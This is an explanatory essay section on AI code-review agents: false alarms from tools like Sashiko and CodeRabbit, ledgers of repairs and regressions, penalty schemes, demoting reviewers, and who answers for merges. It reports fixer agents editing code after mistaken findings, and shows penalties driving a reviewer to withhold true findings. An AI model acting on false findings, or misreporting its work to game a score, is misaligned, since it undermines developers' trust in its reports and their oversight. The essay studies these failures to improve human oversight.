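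## Holding reviewers to account for wrong comments

Tests and edit limits apply to the fixer's work, so even if they block a bad edit, the reviewer agent that prompted it can still make the same wrong comment on the next patch.

Holding a reviewer agent to account means changing what the pipeline does with its findings, because the agent has no reputation to lose by repeatedly raising false alarms, as a person would. A team can require proof of each finding, record what each reviewer's findings led to, and take away a reviewer's power to block changes. It can also name a person who is responsible for the merge, the step that adds a change to the project.

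### False alarms that convince people

Linux kernel developers argued about false alarms through the spring of 2026, after a Google engineer announced Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches. In one exchange between readers of LWN, a news site that covers Linux, Paf (2026) pointed out in *False positive identification rate* that Sashiko had caught about half the bugs in a test set that human reviewers had missed.

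Another reader, iabervon, replied that this didn't show that Sashiko made the code better. If its other comments led developers to introduce twice as many bugs as it caught, the code would get worse. iabervon worried about "overly convincing false positives" and doubted that developers always react correctly to them, though people tend to assume that developers will ignore a false alarm and lose only time.

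Paf answered that this was fair in the abstract but "seems overblown." In Paf's experience, Sashiko had never been wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and its weaker comments were phrased as doubts. These are two readers' opinions, given without counts. In *Neat*, a third reader, calvinowens (2026), described a milder problem, in which Sashiko found a real bug but proposed confusing solutions "which I allowed to confuse me."

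The worry is more serious when an agent makes the edits. Paf could read a comment and decide not to act on it, but the Gemini models in Bui's experiment edited code after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received.

### Making the reviewer prove the finding

In the triage procedure described earlier, whoever receives a finding has to check it. Putting the burden of proof on the reviewer agent moves that work to the reviewer. For each finding, even if there are 300, the reviewer must name the requirement that the code violates and demonstrate the failure with a failing test or a concrete input. The fixer may not edit anything until the reviewer has done so.

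The pipeline can do part of the checking automatically. Suppose a reviewer claims that `can_read` excludes the final item and submits this test:

```python
assert can_read([7, 8, 9], 2)
```

The test passes on the current code, so the pipeline drops the finding before the fixer sees it. But the reviewer could have submitted a different test:

```python
assert can_read([7, 8, 9], 3)
```

This test fails because the function correctly returns false. The mistake is in the test, and only comparing it with the requirement will reveal that.

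Some commercial reviewers already do some checking before they comment. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes agents that search for bugs in parallel, verify them to filter out false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. Findings about timing bugs still need to go to a person, as in the triage procedure.

### A ledger for two reviewers

A burden of proof applies to one finding at a time, but a team needs a record of many findings to judge a reviewer. Without that record, experienced people can reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. Kozlowski (2026) started the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, where he estimated that 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false. Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, replied that 80% to 90% of the findings he had seen were true. Both figures were rough impressions, and the two men may have seen reviews of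 very different code.

Here is an invented ledger for two reviewer agents that checked the same patches, with the same fixer acting on their findings.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 100 | 300 |
| Repairs | 40 | 50 |
| Regressions | 2 | 20 |
| Repairs per regression | 20 | 2.5 |

B leads to more repairs, but it also leads to ten times as many regressions. Let *c* be the cost of a regression, measured in repairs, so that *c* = 1 means that a regression does as much harm as a repair does good. Then:

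value of A = 40 − 2*c*

value of B = 50 − 20*c*

| Cost of a regression | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 repairs | 39.5 | 45 |
| 1 repair | 38 | 30 |
| 3 repairs | 34 | −10 |

The two are equal when *c* is about 0.56. B is better only if a regression does less than about 56% as much harm as a repair does good, which might be true of a prototype that nobody uses yet. In a finished product, a regression often does more harm than an old bug, because people already rely on the behaviour it breaks.

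The team could also run both reviewers. If they find entirely different bugs, adding B to A is worth 50 − 20*c* repairs, which is positive as long as one regression cancels out fewer than 2.5 repairs. If A would have found 30 of B's 50 bugs, B adds only 20 repairs, and the limit drops to 1. The ledger should therefore show which bugs only one reviewer found.

If a person has to read every finding, their time counts too. If reading 20 findings offsets the benefit of one repair, reading offsets 5 repairs for A and 15 for B. This cancels B's lead of ten repairs, even before counting regressions.

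A's record may also be partly luck. If both reviewers had the same underlying rate of regressions per finding, A would still have two or fewer of the 22 about 6% of the time. Some of the regressions may also be the fixer's fault. Undoing each block of an edit, as described in the section on detection, can show whether a false finding or the fixer's overreach caused the damage. The ledger should count the two separately.

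### What published figures count

Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. The tool averages 7.5 findings on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50 lines.

Engineers may never have checked some of the findings that they didn't mark as wrong, as with CodeRabbit's unanswered comments. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show that more than 99% of the findings are right.

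Sashiko's announcement, quoted in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026), reports that the tool found 53% of 1,000 known bugs but gives no figure for false alarms. Roman Gushchin, who announced it, called false alarms "much harder" to measure, though from reading reviews by hand he judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong." He asked for help assembling a set of commits known to be correct, which would make false alarms measurable. Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, found the tool useful but said it had got "quite a bit wrong," and he wanted fewer false alarms before it sent reviews by email.

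A reviewer's hit rate also depends on whether it is counted per review or per comment, and a fixer that acts on each comment separately needs the per-comment rate. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute over a hit rate of about 60% cited by Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko a required step for memory-management patches. Stoakes objected that the figure was per review, not per comment. If ten reviews contain five comments each, and six of the reviews have exactly one correct comment while the other four have none, the hit rate is 60% per review but 12% (6 of 50) per comment.

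None of these figures counts the regressions that followed from a finding, so they could fill in only part of the ledger.

### Rejection as a measure of error

Developers' replies are the easiest data to collect for a record of reviewers' wrong comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* used them to train small models that predict which CodeRabbit comments developers will reject, so that a filter could hold those comments back. It trained the models on 30,776 comments and tested them on another 297 that people had labelled.

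The best predictor, based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, read both the comment and the code change. It flagged 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and developers had rejected 68% of the ones it flagged. The F1 score, which combines those two numbers, was 76%. GPT-5.1, which was not trained for this task, scored at most 24%.

The trained filter's F1 of 76% is only four points higher than the score from flagging every comment, which would be 72% at the full dataset's rejection rate of 56.3%. Out of 1,000 comments, developers would reject 563 and accept or discuss the other 437. The filter would raise the share of these useful comments from 44% to 74%, but it would do so by holding back about 720 comments, including about 230 of the useful ones, which is more than half of them. These numbers would change if the test sample had a different rejection rate.

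Rejection also doesn't prove that a comment was wrong, since many of the rejected comments were technically valid. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a new function didn't handle failed requests. The developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." The comment described the code correctly, but the developer had a sensible reason to ignore it. A filter trained on such replies could learn to hide the same warning when the prototype becomes a product. Acceptance doesn't prove that a comment was correct either, because a developer can accept a false alarm.

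A fixer still needs to know which findings the developers rejected, because an edit they don't want is a bad edit even if the finding is true. The ledger should have one column for false findings and another for true but unwanted ones. Both are reasons to leave the code alone, but only the false ones count against the reviewer's accuracy.

### How penalties silence true findings

Suppose a team scores a reviewer agent, giving it 1 point for a true finding and taking away *k* points for a false alarm. If the reviewer is right with probability *p*, reporting a finding earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k* points. That is positive only if:

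*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

Suppose the reviewer has 100 possible findings. It is 90% sure of 40 of them, 60% sure of 30 and 20% sure of the other 30. If its confidence is accurate, 60 of the findings are true.

| Penalty for a false alarm | Confidence needed | True findings reported | False alarms reported | True findings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 16 | 6 |
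| 4 | 80% | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 60 |

A penalty of 1 for wrong comments removes 24 false alarms and loses only six true findings. Raising it to 4 removes another 12 false alarms but loses 18 more true findings. At 10, the reviewer's best strategy is to make no comments.

The penalty for a wrong comment should depend on how much harm a false alarm can do. It can be low if a person reads every finding or every edit must pass strong tests, and it should be higher if the fixer applies everything. The penalty can also vary by subject. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another kernel developer in the thread that Kozlowski started, thought a tool with only 20% to 30% of a reviewer's accuracy would be worth having if it were good at spotting security problems.

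Having no penalty for wrong comments can also lead people to ignore correct ones. Another LWN reader, pm215 (2026), recalls in the comment *Everyone insane or what?* that the makers of Coverity, a tool that checks code without running it, warned about false alarms. Users who get too many stop paying attention to the tool and probably ignore the real problems it finds as well. Kozlowski had already stopped reading Sashiko's emails.

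### Losing and earning the power to block

A team can avoid some of this loss by demoting a reviewer instead of silencing it. Its findings remain visible to people but no longer block a merge or trigger an edit.

Kernel developers have used a similar idea in the other direction, giving a reviewer more influence as its reviews proved reliable. Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, describes how the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, tried out Sashiko. At first its reviews went only to each patch's author and the maintainer. Once the developers judged that false alarms were rare enough, they decided to have the reviews copied to their whole mailing list. Developers of other parts of the kernel decide for themselves.

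A rule for demoting reviewers has to allow for bad luck. Suppose a team tolerates false alarms in 10% of a reviewer's blocking findings and checks them in batches of 20. If three false alarms in a batch led to demotion, a reviewer that was wrong exactly 10% of the time would fail 32% of its batches. If the threshold were five, that reviewer would fail only 4%, while one that was wrong 30% of the time would fail 76%.

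It makes sense to keep separate records for firm and tentative findings, since Paf found Sashiko's firm claims more reliable. Some tools already have labels that would help with this. Anthropic's *code review* documentation shows findings sorted into "Important" and "Nit", and a team could let only the important ones block a merge.

A record also applies only to one combination of model, prompt and tools, so the team should start a new one when any of these changes. Demotion doesn't improve the reviewer. Laurent Pinchart, also writing in the kernel thread, accepted mistakes from junior reviewers because they improve with practice, but said that bots don't learn from these exchanges. CodeRabbit does store developers' feedback for use in later reviews. Even so, one developer had to point out that the problem it was reporting already had an issue, which the developer had previously asked CodeRabbit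 to create.

### Adding a second reviewer

Another possible remedy is to have a second reviewer check the first. The section on gates showed that two related models, each passing 10% of bad patches, might both pass 7% of them instead of 1%. Gao and colleagues give a formula for this. If two reviewers pass shares *f₁* and *f₂* of the bad patches, then:

share of bad patches that both pass = *f₁* × *f₂* + *D*

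*D* is the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes. For the two Qwen models, the correlation between mistakes (φ) was 0.641, where 0 means unrelated. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, *D* is φ × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.058, which accounts for most of the 7%.

That estimate is rough because the uncertainty range for φ runs from 0.10 to 0.94, which would put the answer anywhere from 2% to 9%. The correlation also changes with how many programs the reviewers accept overall, so a team can't measure it once and reuse it at a different setting.

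Gao and colleagues measured how much bad code both models accepted. Regressions caused by review depend more on how often two reviewers raise the same false alarm, which nobody seems to have measured. A second reviewer's effect would also depend on how the pipeline combines the two verdicts. The next table assumes that each reviewer passes 10% of bad patches and rejects 10% of correct ones, and that false alarms overlap as much as the Qwen models' wrong approvals did.

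| Rule | Bad patches that get through | Correct patches sent to the fixer |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two can send a patch back | 7% (1% if unrelated) | 13% (19% if unrelated) |
| Both must agree to send a patch back | 13% (19% if unrelated) | 7% (1% if unrelated) |

Letting either of two reviewers send a patch back catches more bad code but exposes more correct code to needless edits. Requiring both to agree before a patch is sent back protects correct code but lets more bugs through. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, both rules perform more like a single reviewer.

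Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms overlap. The agents in *Refute-or-Promote* all endorsed the same nonexistent flaw, and most of the false alarms that Shen and colleagues examined were about real defects. A second reviewer that ran the code would probably see the same defect and agree with the first. It would help more if the first reviewer had misread the code than if it had misjudged what the patch was supposed to change.

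### Who answers for the merge

It is unclear whether a person still needs to approve code that agents write, review and edit. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that routine changes no longer need a person's approval. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and agents produce code faster than people can read it. Monperrus expects people reviewing AI-written code to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, which gives only the appearance of a check. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, and call in a person when it is uncertain or the risk is high.

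Monperrus also replies to several objections. To catch defects that one agent misses, a pipeline could require several agents to all approve a change. Ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, belong in planning and in monitoring after release. The proposal keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code where the law requires a named person to be responsible.

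The reply about consensus is the weakest of these. Related agents can miss the same bug, and if every agent must approve, any one of them can send correct code back for editing. Monperrus discusses bugs that agents miss but not the regressions that their false alarms might cause. The paper draws on existing studies and includes no new experiment. It also calls agent reviews "instantaneous," but Anthropic's take about 20 minutes on average.

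Kamalı and colleagues agree that review has become a bottleneck but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the more code AI writes, the more a team depends on review to control quality and establish who is responsible. In their proposal, agents gather context and coordinate the work while people make the important decisions. They cite a finding that reviewers with AI help report more minor problems but don't report a greater number of serious ones. Their answer to people approving whatever looks right is less complete, because they list overreliance on AI as an open challenge. Their proposal is also untested.

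Reviewers give some support to both sides. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common. Respondents wanted a limited scope, evidence beyond passing automatic checks, and an identifiable person who would own the code after the merge, but they didn't reject AI-written code on principle. The survey doesn't show whether having an owner prevents regressions.

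Kernel developers faced a practical version of this question in May 2026, when Sashiko began adding "Reviewed-by" tags to patches in which it found no problems. Kozlowski objected that only a person can make that statement. Roeck replied that no rule limited the tag to people, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews more than human ones. Corbet (2026), who wrote the text that defines the tag, said he had been thinking of human reviewers and suggested "Scanned-by" for tools.

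Ryabitsev (2026) gave the most practical reason in that thread. Adding a name to a commit is a "binding responsibility," and many tools send later messages about the code to the addresses in the commit's tags. If a regression appears, a message to a bot may not reach anyone who can fix it. Gushchin paused the tags and agreed to report clean reviews in ordinary text instead. The kernel's rules on authorship are similar. *README: add AI Coding Assistants section* summarizes them: an AI agent may not sign off on a patch, and the person who submits it takes responsibility.

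Ryabitsev's argument is compatible with much of what Monperrus proposes, because a person can answer for a change without having read every line. A team could let agents review routine edits and still name an owner who receives the regression reports, can demote a reviewer, and must approve any change to a protected test. Naming an owner doesn't guarantee that the edit is safe, though, since Debian's faulty OpenSSL change also had a named maintainer.
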